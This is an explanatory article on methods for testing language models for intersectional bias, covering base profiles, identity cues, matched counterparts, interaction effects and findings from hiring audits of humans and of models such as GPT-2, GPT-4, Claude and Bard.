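# Adding minority identities to base profiles when testing language models for bias

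## What it means to add an identity to a test profile

People now use language models to rank job applicants and answer patients' questions. Researchers mostly test these models for bias by writing two descriptions of a person that differ only in identity and checking whether the model's answers differ. Most tests vary one identity at a time, usually race or gender. Others add an identity, such as a disability or a sexual orientation, to a description that may already state race and gender. They then check whether the combination affects the model's answers as the effects of each identity alone would predict.

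Take a job application from a Black man with six years of payroll experience. The tester shows it to a model in four versions: as written, with a line saying that he is disabled, with a line saying that he is gay, and with both lines. Everything else stays the same. Each time the model answers yes or no to the question of whether to interview him. Four answers say very little, so the tester repeats the exercise with several hundred different applications and counts how often each version gets a yes. Suppose the interview rates come out like this (the numbers are hypothetical):

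| | Orientation not stated | Gay |
|---|---|---|
| **Disability not stated** | 80% | 40% |
| **Disabled** | 60% | 30% |

The application as written is the *base profile*. This one states race and gender, but a base profile can also state no identity. Disability and sexual orientation are the *added attributes*, and "disabled" and "gay" are *values* that these attributes can take. The line that states the identity is the *cue*, though a name, a club membership or an award can also be a cue. All the test profiles with the same combination of values form a *cell*, so the table has four cells, and the bottom right one holds every application from a disabled gay man.

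Adding only the disability line lowers the applicant's interview rate by 20 points, from 80% to 60%, and adding only the orientation line lowers it by 40 points, to 40%. If the two effects simply added up, an applicant with both lines would lose 60 points and get an interview 20% of the time. This 20% is the *additive prediction*. The observed rate is 30%, and the difference of +10 points is the *interaction* (30 − 60 − 40 + 80 = 10). Equivalently, the disability line lowers the rate by 20 points when the application leaves orientation out, but by only 10 when it says the applicant is gay.

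So the interaction is positive even though the disabled gay applicant fares worst. Both penalties apply to him, but together they lower his rate by less than their sum. (The same four rates show no interaction when compared as ratios instead of percentage-point differences.) Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, point out that many audits report intersectional bias whenever a combination fares worse than each of its attributes alone. The hypothetical rates meet that rule, and a reader would probably conclude that each identity increases the penalty for the other.

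The *main effect* of a value is the change linked to it, averaged over the other attributes. Disability lowers the rate by 20 points in one column and 10 in the other, so its main effect is −15. By the same reasoning, the main effect of "gay" is −35. Adding both main effects to the base rate gives 80 − 15 − 35 = 30, which is the observed rate for the profile with both identities. This sum equals the observed rate for any four numbers, so using it as the additive prediction can never reveal an interaction.

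There are two correct ways to predict the result for applicants who are both disabled and gay. A tester can start from the base profile and add the change each line makes on its own, as above. Or the tester can start from the average of all four cells (52.5%) and add the differences between that average and the averages for all disabled applicants and all gay applicants (−7.5 and −17.5 points). The second method predicts 27.5% and gives an interaction of +2.5 points, a quarter of what the first method gives from the same data. Rahul and colleagues use the second definition, so readers need to know which starting point a published interaction uses before they can interpret its size.

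### From employers to language models

The method comes from labour economics. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers matched applications that differ in one signal and count the replies to each version. Researchers in the United Kingdom were using such studies to test for racial discrimination by 1970. The usual reference point today is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), for which the researchers sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. For most advertisements, they sent a pair of stronger résumés and a pair of weaker ones, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name.

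Names were assigned at random, so the same résumé sometimes went out under a name like Lakisha Washington and sometimes under one like Emily Walsh. Any difference in callbacks therefore has to come from the name. Earlier studies had sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but critics doubted that any two actors could match, and the actors knew what the study was for. Résumés avoid both problems. Those with White names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, a gap about as large as the increase from eight more years of experience.

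The experiment also contains a two-by-two table like the one above, with résumé quality in place of a second identity. Weaker résumés with White names got callbacks 8.50% of the time. The rate was 2.29 points higher for stronger résumés with White names and 2.31 points lower for weaker résumés with Black names. If these two effects simply added, stronger résumés with Black names would get callbacks 8.48% of the time. The observed rate was 6.70%, an interaction of about −1.8 points, so better credentials seemed to help Black applicants less than White applicants.

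Bertrand and Mullainathan give a p-value for the gain within each race (0.056 for White names and 0.61 for Black names), but neither tests the difference between the gains. By a rough calculation from the same figures, the standard error of that difference is about 1.6 points, so chance could easily have produced it. The racial gap was clear in the same data, but interactions such as this difference are generally harder to estimate precisely than main effects, and nearly 5,000 résumés were not enough to establish this one.

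Economists still use the design, now with race and gender crossed. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, analysed 36,880 applications that they had sent to 9,220 advertisements in 2016 and 2017. In management jobs, callback rates for Black men, White women and Black women were all between 18% and 28% below the rate for White men. Adding the penalties for Black men and White women would therefore put Black women at least 36% below White men, but their rate was at most 28% below. As in the hypothetical table, there is a penalty for the combination, but it is smaller than the sum of the two parts. These are point estimates, and the interaction would need a test of its own.

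### The General Motors case

The argument that a combination of identities needs its own examination comes from law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that looking at race discrimination and sex discrimination separately doesn't show how Black women are treated. Courts had based their idea of sex discrimination on white women and their idea of race discrimination on Black men, so they could miss a harm that fell only on Black women.

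Her first example is a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis plant, which laid off the most recently hired workers first. The employment figures appear in the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. By late 1973 it employed 155 Black women among roughly 8,500 workers. The January 1974 layoffs affected workers hired as far back as May 1968, and every Black woman at the plant except the janitor lost her job.

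The trial court first considered sex discrimination. General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the court saw no past exclusion of women for the seniority system to carry forward. Crenshaw points out that those women were white. The court then dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race suit against the company. It would not hear a claim on behalf of Black women specifically, who could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The judge worried in part that protected classes would multiply by "permutation and combination", a problem that designers of bias tests also face. On appeal, the Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning, but it upheld part of the outcome on other grounds.

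In the vocabulary of the hypothetical test, the trial court checked women as a whole and never looked at the cell for Black women.

Crenshaw wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and Rahul and colleagues use that line as the starting point for their statistical test. In her fuller account, Black women sometimes face discrimination similar to white women's, sometimes discrimination similar to Black men's, often both together, and sometimes discrimination as Black women specifically. An additive prediction covers "both together" fairly well, and only discrimination against Black women specifically would register as an interaction.

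Rahul and colleagues call the interaction a working definition, distinct from the theory's own. That seems right, because a model with no interaction can still be badly biased. If the disabled gay applicant's rate had been exactly 20%, he would have lost 60 percentage points to two ordinary biases, but a report that gave only the interaction would show zero.

### Why testers go beyond race and gender

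Researchers can run a correspondence study tens of thousands of times when a language model takes the employer's place. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name, and asked for a one-word decision on whether to offer a phone screen. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. The later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. The gender results followed much the same pattern, and GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no detectable gap on either race or gender.

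Very uneven treatment could occur alongside GPT-5.4-mini's two zero gaps, because Gao and colleagues report race and gender separately, although they built profiles for all four combinations. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. In a population split evenly by race and gender, a classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants, so both gaps are zero even though it rejects every Black woman. Nothing in the GPT-5.4-mini results suggests that the model behaves this way, but separate race and gender gaps could not reveal it if it did.

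Some evidence suggests that real models do milder versions of this. Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025), in *HINTER*, took existing texts, swapped one identity word, then another, then both, and recorded when a model's answer changed. GPT-3.5 rated the tone of one film review as negative, and still did when either "British" was changed to "Pakistani" or "people" to "trans women". When both were changed, it rated the tone as positive. Across 18 models, 14.61% of the double changes altered the answer. In 16.62% of those cases, or roughly 2.4% of all double changes, neither single change had altered it.

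These hidden cases are weaker evidence of interaction than they seem. When a model can answer only "positive" or "negative", two identities may each have too small an effect to change the answer alone but change it together, even if their effects simply add up. The cases do show that a tester who changes one identity at a time will miss some changes in the model's answers.

The other reason to go further is that the larger interactions may involve attributes that a race-and-gender test leaves out. Rahul and colleagues had 13 open models rate 10,000 invented Indian personas, each with six identity attributes, on personality and mental health questionnaires. On average, only 22 of the 738 pairs of identity values they tested showed an interaction in the resulting trait scores, so most combinations looked additive. The interactions clustered, with gender identity and sexual orientation the largest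 pairing in every model. A follow-up that changed only two labels at a time found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. The effects were small in everyday terms. For example, a typical model gave a queer transgender persona 0.28 points less anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 21, than expected from adding the separate effects of the two labels. Questionnaire ratings cannot establish whether effects of that size matter in hiring or medicine.

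Hiring tests have begun to add such attributes too, though not always in combination. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) compares candidates with identical qualifications and examines how the effect of disclosing a disability varies with gender and with race. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) instead start from résumés that state no identity and add one at a time, including age, gender and a disability signal. This design can measure the effect of each identity alone but not how identities interact, because no résumé carries two of the added identities.

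Two difficulties affect almost every design choice in a test that combines identities. The first is confounding, because a cue meant to signal an identity can also convey other information. For this reason, Bertrand and Mullainathan signalled race through names and avoided membership of minority organisations. The second is that the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of attributes, which leaves less data for each combination.

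## Choosing the base profile and the identities to add

A test can reveal an interaction only between identities that it varies. The payroll worker in the earlier example is a Black man in all four versions of his application, so those versions show how disability and sexual orientation combine for Black men. They can't show whether the two combine differently for white men or for Black women. A tester who wants to know that has to vary race or gender in the base profile as well. With "gay" as the only added value, and two races and two genders in play, the options are:

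| Base profile | Versions | What the tester can measure |
|---|---|---|
| No stated identity | 2 (applicant, gay applicant) | The effect of adding "gay" when the profile leaves race and gender out |
| Gender only | 4 (man, gay man, woman, gay woman) | The effect for men, the effect for women, and the interaction with gender |
| Race and gender crossed | 8 (the same four for each race) | The effect in each race-and-gender group, and whether it depends on race, on gender or on the particular pairing |

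A base with no stated identity needs the fewest profiles and works well for first checking whether a model reacts to an identity at all. It can also reveal an interaction between two added identities, such as disabled and gay, if some profiles include both. The crossed base needs four times as many profiles, which is worthwhile if the effect of an added identity differs between groups. Experiments with human evaluators suggest that it sometimes does.

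### Evidence that the base matters

In an experiment that the sociologist David Pedulla published in 2014, being gay lowered the salary that evaluators recommended for a white man and raised it for a Black man. According to Princeton University's *Negative stereotypes can cancel each other out on résumés* (2014), Pedulla asked 231 white participants to suggest a starting salary for an applicant for assistant manager of a large retail store. Each participant saw one of four résumés, which differed only in the applicant's name (Brad Miller or Darnell Jackson) and in whether he had been president of the "Student Advisory Council" or the "Gay Student Advisory Council" at college.

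Pacific Standard's *When Stereotypes Cancel Each Other Out* (2014) reports that participants recommended a salary $6,014 lower for the gay white applicant than for the straight white one, but over $6,000 higher for the gay Black applicant than for the straight Black one. The effect of being gay therefore differed by roughly $12,000 between the white and Black applicants, which is the size of the interaction. A tester who used only the white applicant's résumés, under the name Brad Miller, would have found a penalty, while one who used only the Black applicant's, under the name Darnell Jackson, would have found a benefit. A tester who mixed the names and reported a single average would have found an effect close to zero.

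Pedulla's explanation is that white evaluators tend to see Black men as threatening and gay men as effeminate, and that these two stereotypes offset each other. Participants rated the gay Black applicant as less threatening than the straight Black one, and there is some evidence that this accounts for part of the salary difference.

The experiment was small, with about 58 readers per résumé and one name representing each race. Accounts of it also differ. The Society Pages, a sociology website, reports 418 respondents and a $7,000 gap between the two Black applicants, perhaps because it includes respondents who were not white.

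A much larger field experiment found an interaction in the same direction, but no benefit for gay Black men. Chang, Kirgios and Zlatev (2026), in *Race, Sexual Orientation, and Intersectionality in Distributive Negotiation Outcomes for Men*, emailed 3,000 people who were selling used cars on the website Craigslist. The fictitious buyer had a white, Black or East Asian man's name, mentioned either "my wife" or "my husband", and asked whether the price was negotiable. Sellers replied within 72 hours at these rates:

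| | Straight | Gay |
|---|---|---|
| **White** | 58.5% | 50.9% |
| **Black** | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| **East Asian** | 57.7% | 57.8% |

Being gay lowered the reply rate for white men by almost 8 points and made practically no difference for Black or East Asian men. With Black and East Asian men pooled, the effect of being gay differed from the effect for white men by 8.1 points (95% interval 0.6 to 15.6, p = 0.035). When each group was compared with white men separately, neither difference was significant at the 5% level, even with about 500 sellers in each cell. The experiment also found no significant differences in the final price. The evidence that being gay disadvantages white men more is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps Black men, though replying to a buyer and setting a salary are different decisions.

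Chang and colleagues included East Asian men for a reason that carries over to model tests. Four theories of how people respond to combined identities make different predictions here:

- *Double jeopardy* predicts that gay men of colour do worse than straight men of colour, since they face two kinds of prejudice.
- *Intersectional invisibility* predicts that they do better, because people see them as less typical of their racial group and apply its stereotypes less.
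- *MOSAIC*, a model of how stereotypes combine, predicts that gay Black men do better and gay East Asian men do worse. The stereotype of gay men as feminine conflicts with common stereotypes of Black men but matches those of East Asian men.
- The *lens-based account* holds that people attend to whichever identity is most salient. If that is race, being gay makes no difference within a minority group.

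The reply rates fit the last theory best, although Chang and colleagues concede that it is hard to falsify because it allows several predictions. With only Black and white buyers, the experiment could not have distinguished intersectional invisibility from MOSAIC. A tester with a theory in mind should therefore choose identities for which its predictions differ from those of competing theories.

### An early test with a gender-only base

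In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) ran an early large test of combined identities in a language model. They used the small version of GPT-2, then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. GPT-2 only continues a text, so they gave it the opening "The [X][Y] works as a ..." and recorded the job it generated. Y was "man" or "woman", and X was either blank or one of 13 labels for ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation.

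That makes 28 prompts, and the researchers collected 7,000 completions of each. Another 200,000 completions began with a first name instead, for a total of 396,000. The researchers left these out of the main analysis because every first name already suggests a gender and a region, so there is no baseline to compare it with.

For each common job, Kirk and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is:

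log-odds(job) = β₀ + β₁ · woman + γ · label + δ · (label × woman)

Here β₁ is the effect of "woman" when there is no label, and γ is the effect of a label such as "Muslim" for men. The interaction, δ, is the extra change when the label describes a woman. Because the equation is in log-odds, δ is zero when a label multiplies the odds of a job by the same factor for both genders, even if the changes in percentage points differ.

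Of the 262 regressions, the gender term was statistically significant in 59% to 71%, depending on the category of label, and the interaction terms in 26% to 31% on average. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so GPT-2 did treat some combinations differently from what the separate labels predicted. But while including gender raised the pseudo-R², a measure of how well a regression fits the data, by about 3.3 percentage points on average, including the interactions raised it by only about 0.4 more. Kirk and colleagues call the interactions "highly relevant", which seems overstated for the typical job. With 7,000 completions per prompt, even small differences reach significance.

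The regressions also show a problem with leaving an identity unstated. They used "man" with no label as the reference group. "Gay" significantly changed the odds of a job in 51% of regressions, and "straight" did in 44%. For race, the figures were 55% for "Black", 49% for "white" and 42% for "Asian". Stating the majority identity changed the answers about as often as stating a minority one, possibly because people rarely write "straight man" unless orientation is already the subject. A tester who compares "gay man" only with "man" will therefore attribute to being gay some of the effect of mentioning orientation. Adding a "straight man" version lets the tester separate the effect of being gay from the effect of mentioning orientation.

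The study is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and was not trained to follow instructions, so its job completions can't be used to predict how a current model ranks applicants. The base profile also limited what the study could find. The study combined each label only with gender, so GPT-2 never completed a sentence about a Black lesbian or a conservative Muslim.

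### Grounds for adding an identity

Testers can take a first list of identities from the law where the system operates. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring and promotion tools that have not had a bias audit within the past year. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the audit must calculate selection rates for the sex and race or ethnicity categories that employers report to the federal government. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, the audit must cover at least sex, race and ethnicity, and the intersections of these. The auditor also calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group.

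Crossing race with sex matters because the classifier that Kearns and colleagues imagined would pass separate audits for each but fail this one. The minimum list covers only those categories, so a tool can meet it without anyone checking how it treats disabled or gay applicants. The audit also compares groups whose qualifications may differ, whereas a test with matched profiles holds qualifications fixed, so an employer could reasonably want both.

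DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. In Illinois, amendments to the Human Rights Act have prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). That act protects disability and sexual orientation as well as race and sex, so employers there have a legal reason to test for more than New York City requires.

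Evidence that people discriminate against an identity is another reason to include it. *Pride and Prejudice* reports a large audit of US employers in which researchers answered 1,769 job advertisements across seven states with two made-up résumés each. One of the two, chosen at random, mentioned a gay campus group, and the other mentioned a comparison group. Employers discriminated significantly against the apparently gay men in some states but not in others, a pattern that seemed to follow local attitudes and antidiscrimination laws. A tester who copies this design should therefore choose which places the profiles and job advertisements mention, since a model might also respond to location.

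Evidence of bias in people is more useful for choosing which identities to test than for predicting the results. Employers in the 2004 résumé study favoured white-sounding names, but the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested did not.

An identity's relevance to the task depends partly on whether the system will ever receive information about it. A résumé screener will receive details of club memberships and awards, and a chatbot with long-term memory may have stored its user's religion or income. Relevance also depends on whether the identity could properly change the answer. Age can matter to a medical recommendation, for example, so giving younger and older patients different recommendations isn't necessarily bias.

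In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether details about a user in a chatbot's memory affect how well it answers multiple-choice questions about other people's emotions. The user's identity should be irrelevant to those questions. To check this before the test, they showed annotators pairs of contrasting user backgrounds and asked whether two such people, both trying to answer correctly, would choose different answers. They removed any question for which at least 20% of the judgments were yes, which eliminated nine questions from each of two tests. Testers in hiring or medicine could screen their questions in much the same way.

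### Sexual orientation

Sexual orientation is hard to add to a profile without also changing the information about gender. "Lesbian" specifies both, so it can't go into a base profile that omits gender, and it has no exact counterpart for men. Kirk and colleagues used "gay" for men and "lesbian" for women. The interaction between gender and this orientation was significant in 35% of their regressions, compared with 26% for "straight", which they used for both genders. Some of that difference could come from the change of word rather than the combination of identities.

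Using "gay woman" keeps the word "gay" constant for both genders, though a model may associate it mainly with men. "Bisexual" works equally well for both genders but names a different identity. If the profile mentions a spouse, as Chang and colleagues did, "my husband" implies that a man is gay but that a woman is straight. The safest course is probably to test more than one wording and see whether the interaction persists.

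The stereotypes differ by gender as well. According to research that Chang and colleagues review, people tend to expect gay men to be feminine and gay women to be masculine, so the same job might favour one group and disadvantage the other. Results for gay men can't be assumed to apply to lesbians. *Discrimination against Queer Women in the U.S. Workforce* reports a separate audit of 775 administrative job postings. Its résumés used only two white women's names, Sarah and Ashley, so the audit can't show whether employers treat queer women differently from gay men, or queer Black women differently from queer white women.

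Earnings data suggest that such differences exist. *The Sexual Orientation Wage Gap for Racial Minorities* compares pay gaps that remain unexplained after accounting for other characteristics. Among men, the penalty for being both gay and a racial minority was larger than the sum of the two separate penalties, the reverse of Pedulla's result. Minority lesbians earned more than the sum would predict. Both findings for men can be right, because wages also reflect which jobs people apply for and many other things that an experiment holds constant. Still, these results leave little basis for assuming a direction in advance, and when the added identity is sexual orientation, they support testing it with every combination of race and gender.

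### Political affiliation

Political affiliation differs from the other attributes because it is a belief that people choose and can change. Kirk and colleagues describe it as legally protected, but its legal status depends on the place. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal law on employment discrimination, does not list it, but the District of Columbia's Human Rights Act does. Treating liberal and conservative applicants differently may be lawful in one city and unlawful in another, even if most people would object to it in both.

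Political affiliation has no fixed minority value. Conservatives are a minority in some cities and professions and a majority in others, so "conservative" can't be compared with a default the way "disabled" can. If a test adds only one political side, it can't distinguish a reaction to that side from a reaction to politics in general.

In the GPT-2 results, the most common jobs for a man with no label were security guard, manager and waiter. For a "liberal man" they were writer, journalist and lawyer, and for a "conservative man" they were consultant, lawyer and writer. Both labels moved men towards professional work, presumably because texts that mention a man's politics are often about people in such jobs. If only one label had been compared with the unlabelled baseline, the result would have looked like a bias in favour of that side. For women, "waitress" remained the most common job with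 both labels.

A fair comparison therefore needs profiles from at least both political sides, and preferably one that mentions politics without taking a side, such as volunteering at a polling station. The job matters too, because a campaign office may reasonably prefer a supporter of its own candidate, while a payroll department has no such reason. To test a political job, the tester can pair it with the same job on the other side and check whether the model favours a liberal for the liberal campaign as strongly as it favours a conservative for the conservative one.

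### Disability

"Disabled" can describe a wheelchair user, a deaf person or someone with severe depression, and a model may respond quite differently to each. If it penalises applicants with one condition and slightly favours those with another, a test that uses only the general label may produce a score that reflects neither effect. The score would also be hard to act on because it wouldn't show which applicants the model treats unfairly.

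Testers who name a specific condition must again consider whether it is relevant to the job. Blindness rules out driving a delivery van but not running a payroll, so a lower score for a blind applicant could be justified in the first test but would suggest bias in the second. A practical compromise is to choose a few conditions that don't affect the main duties of the job and that differ in some important way, such as one physical and one psychiatric. Testers can also keep the general label, because real applicants use it too. Each extra condition adds another set of cells, though, so testers are tempted to use one catch-all label or to leave disability out.

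### When a small screen justifies leaving an identity out

Fang and colleagues left disability out of their main design and ran a supplementary test to support that decision. The main design combines three values each of age, gender, religion and race into 81 user profiles. For the supplementary test, they took ten of these profiles and added wealth (one of three income bands), education (a bachelor's degree or dropping out of high school) or disability. They described disability in one catch-all sentence about having "a physical or mental impairment or medical condition" that seriously limits daily life.

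Fang and colleagues ran the profiles on three models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-OSS 20B) and compared the scores with t-tests. None of the 12 comparisons was significant, and the lowest p-value was 0.12. They concluded that this supported keeping only the original four attributes, but noted that other attributes deserve further study.

A result like this can rule out only large effects. Fang and colleagues give no effect sizes or confidence intervals for the screen, but the size of the test allows a rough estimate of what it could detect. Ten profiles each answering 33 to 42 questions would produce 330 to 420 answers on each side of a comparison. When a model gets around two-thirds of the questions right, a t-test on that many answers has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 or 10 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

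Most of the effects in the main study were smaller than that. On the emotional understanding test, Fang and colleagues report coefficients of about 1 to 6 points for age, gender, religion and race. They could detect such small effects because they had 81 profiles and used a statistical model that accounts for some questions being harder than others. The t-tests in the screen were much less precise than they could have been, because they treated the two sets of answers as unrelated even though both came from the same questions.

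By the same rough calculation, the disability result for Claude 3.5 Haiku (t = −1.54) corresponds to a difference of about 5 points. If real, that would be one of the larger effects in the study, but the screen was too small to determine whether it is. Another experiment in the same paper gives some reason to suspect that wealth and education also matter. Llama 4 Maverick answered 76% of the questions correctly when its memory described a user with many social and economic advantages, and 71% when it described a disadvantaged one. Those profiles combine many details, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them, but if income alone did cause a 5-point gap, the screen would probably have missed it.

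A more convincing screen would include an attribute already known to affect the same models. If ten profiles were enough to detect a known gender effect, finding no disability effect would be some evidence that there isn't one. The three models in the screen don't appear in the published lists of demographic effects, so readers can't make that comparison.

Even a large screen of this type measures only an attribute's average effect over all the profiles. The crossed design was meant to show how identities combine, and an attribute with no average effect can still interact strongly with another. In Pedulla's experiment, being gay barely changed the average recommended salary across Black and white applicants. A screen for average effects would have dropped sexual orientation from the design, and the experiment would have missed the $12,000 interaction.

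## Signalling the added identity without signalling something else

Almost any wording that adds an identity to a profile also conveys something else. Suppose the payroll applicant lists a leadership award for disabled people. This shows that he is disabled, but also that he has won an award and led something, and a reader may guess that he campaigns for disability rights. If the model then scores him differently, the tester can't tell which of these made the difference. An internship with a political party has the same problem, because it reveals an applicant's politics and also counts as work experience.

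### Kinds of cue

Cues differ in how clearly they convey an identity, how often real applicants use them and what else they convey:

| Cue | Clarity | Realism on a résumé | What else it conveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label ("I am disabled") | Very high | Low | The applicant chose to mention it |
| Name | High for gender, uneven for race, none for disability or politics | High | Social class, education, age, religion, citizenship |
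| Pronouns or title | Very high for men and women | Fairly high | "Mrs" conveys marriage, and listing pronouns may suggest liberal views |
| Membership | Fairly high, though some members are only supporters | High | Activism, social skills, use of spare time |
| Award or scholarship | High if only the group can win it | High for students | Merit, leadership, a smaller field of competitors |
| Career gap | High for parenthood if the résumé gives the reason | Fairly high | Time out of work, rusty skills, caring duties |

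Stating an identity explicitly is the clearest cue, but usually the least realistic. Few applicants write "I am gay" on a résumé, so a model may respond to the unusual disclosure as well as to the identity. Explicit statements suit medical tests better, because doctors' notes often mention a patient's disability.

The choice of cue can change the result. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 ranked applicants for medical residency programmes. It favoured Black and Hispanic applicants in several specialties when the résumé stated their race, but showed much less racial bias when only a surname suggested it. Perhaps GPT-4 often failed to infer race from the surname, or perhaps it was reacting to applicants mentioning race at all. A test with only one kind of cue can't distinguish these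 explanations.

### Disability awards and GPT-4

Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, used awards and memberships as cues. They started from the real CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science, and asked GPT-4 to rank two versions of it for a student research job at a large software company. One version had four extra items that all named the same disability: a finalist's place for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, an appearance on a student panel and membership of a national student association. The control CV omitted these items and had no neutral versions in their place.

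In the winter of 2023, GPT-4 compared the control CV with each of six disability versions ten times. The researchers reasoned that an unbiased model should always prefer the CV with more achievements, but GPT-4 put it first in only 15 of 60 comparisons. They also tried a customised GPT-4 that they instructed to avoid bias against disabled people and follow principles of disability justice.

| Disability named in the four items | Times ranked first out of 10, GPT-4 | Times ranked first out of 10, customised GPT-4 |
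|---|---|---|
| "Disability" in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |

The missing credentials strengthen the finding in one respect. Extra awards should help a CV, so a model that ranks the CV without them higher must be penalising something about the awards by more than they help.

The rankings may reflect something other than disability, though. GPT-4's explanations often described the disabled candidate's work as narrow, or treated advocacy as a distraction from research. They used the term "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) 290 times about the disability versions and 113 times about the control. A candidate with four credentials from an environmental campaign might have drawn the same objection. Other explanations do fit a stereotype about disability. One faulted the autistic candidate for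 showing less leadership, although that CV had the extra leadership award. A model's explanation is weak evidence of why it gave a ranking, so both readings remain possible.

Glazko and colleagues ran part of the missing comparison in a follow-up. They added the same four items with different themes, and GPT-4 ranked the longer CV first 10 times out of 10 with no theme, 6 with an athletics theme and 7 with a Seattle theme. Some of the remaining comparisons were ties, which never happened with the disability versions. GPT-4 evidently did not penalise CVs simply for having extra credentials.

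The follow-up also gives the disability results a fairer benchmark. The blind candidate's five wins are well below the expected ten but close to the athlete's six. The autistic candidate's zero is still clearly worse than six (a Fisher's exact test on those counts gives p = 0.01). These comparisons are rough because every run used the same person's CV and the follow-up used a newer version of GPT-4. The experiment is too old to show how current models behave, but the problem with its control CV is still easy to repeat.

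### Writing a matched counterpart

A matched counterpart is an item that conveys the same things as the cue except for the identity. The "Student Advisory Council" in Pedulla's experiment was a good one, because only the word "Gay" was missing. To write one, a tester can list everything that a reader would learn from the cue, then look for an item that keeps the rest of the list:

| Cue | Possible counterpart | What stays the same |
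|---|---|---|
| Finalist, leadership award for disabled students | Finalist, leadership award for students from Ohio | Merit, leadership, a limited field |
| Volunteer organiser, disability rights group | Volunteer organiser, river conservation group | Organising experience, advocacy |
| Intern, Republican campaign office | Intern, Democratic campaign office | Work experience, interest in politics |
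| Two years' leave to raise children | Two years' leave to care for a sick parent | Time out of work, caring duties |

Deleting "disabled" from the name of the award isn't enough. Glazko and colleagues point out that an award anyone can win may seem more prestigious than one for a small group. They also note that a real applicant who renamed an award would be committing a kind of fraud, whereas many disabled people do leave such items out. Their design therefore suits the practical question of whether an applicant would do better to omit a disability award, but it is less suited to finding out whether GPT-4 is biased against disability.

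Counterparts have side meanings too. An athletics award may suggest that the applicant isn't disabled, and a river conservation group may suggest left-leaning politics. Using two or three counterparts shows whether the result depends on one of them. Counterparts also keep the amount of text roughly equal. Placebo modifiers, which put non-identity words where the cue would go, do the same.

Some side meanings cancel out when the tester measures an interaction. Suppose an award that signals disability also raises every applicant's interview rate by 5 points, separately from any effect of the disability itself. The tester then overestimates the disability effect by 5 points for both straight and gay applicants, but the difference between the two estimates is still correct. The errors no longer cancel if the award helps one group more than the other. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, for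 example, better credentials seemed to help Black applicants less.

Comparing the combined effect of two identities with the sum of their separate effects also fails when both are signalled by the same kind of credential. For example, a model might ignore identity completely but add 5 points for a first award and 1 for a second. An applicant with either a disability award or an award for gay students gains 5 points, so the additive prediction for an applicant with both is 10. The actual gain is 6, so the tester finds an interaction of −4 points that has nothing to do with disability or sexual orientation. To prevent this, the tester can put two awards in every version and vary only whether each one names an identity.

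### Party support, pregnancy and parental leave

Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used a matched counterpart for political affiliation but not for pregnancy. They took 334 résumés from IT, teaching and construction and made four copies of each, with names typical of Black and White men and women. They then asked GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and an early version of Claude to say yes or no to whether a résumé suited a job category. They mainly measured how often each model accepted résumés that came from that category.

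For political affiliation, the researchers added a sentence saying that the applicant was proud to support either the Democratic or the Republican Party through volunteer work. Both versions showed the same volunteering and readiness to mention politics in a job application. Claude favoured Democrats, and GPT-3.5 did so for teaching jobs, with a gap of 30%. Bard treated the two parties about equally. Comparing only the two parties can't show whether the models rewarded Democrats or penalised Republicans. A third version with non-partisan volunteering would have helped to distinguish these.

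Veldanda and colleagues signalled pregnancy by adding a sentence to the end of some women's résumés: "Please note that I am currently pregnant." The comparison résumés had no extra sentence. Claude accepted pregnant applicants significantly less often, but it may have been reacting to the pregnancy, to the oddness of the remark or to both. The researchers acknowledge that applicants rarely write such a thing. They included it as a stress test, and because a hiring system might learn of a pregnancy from another source.

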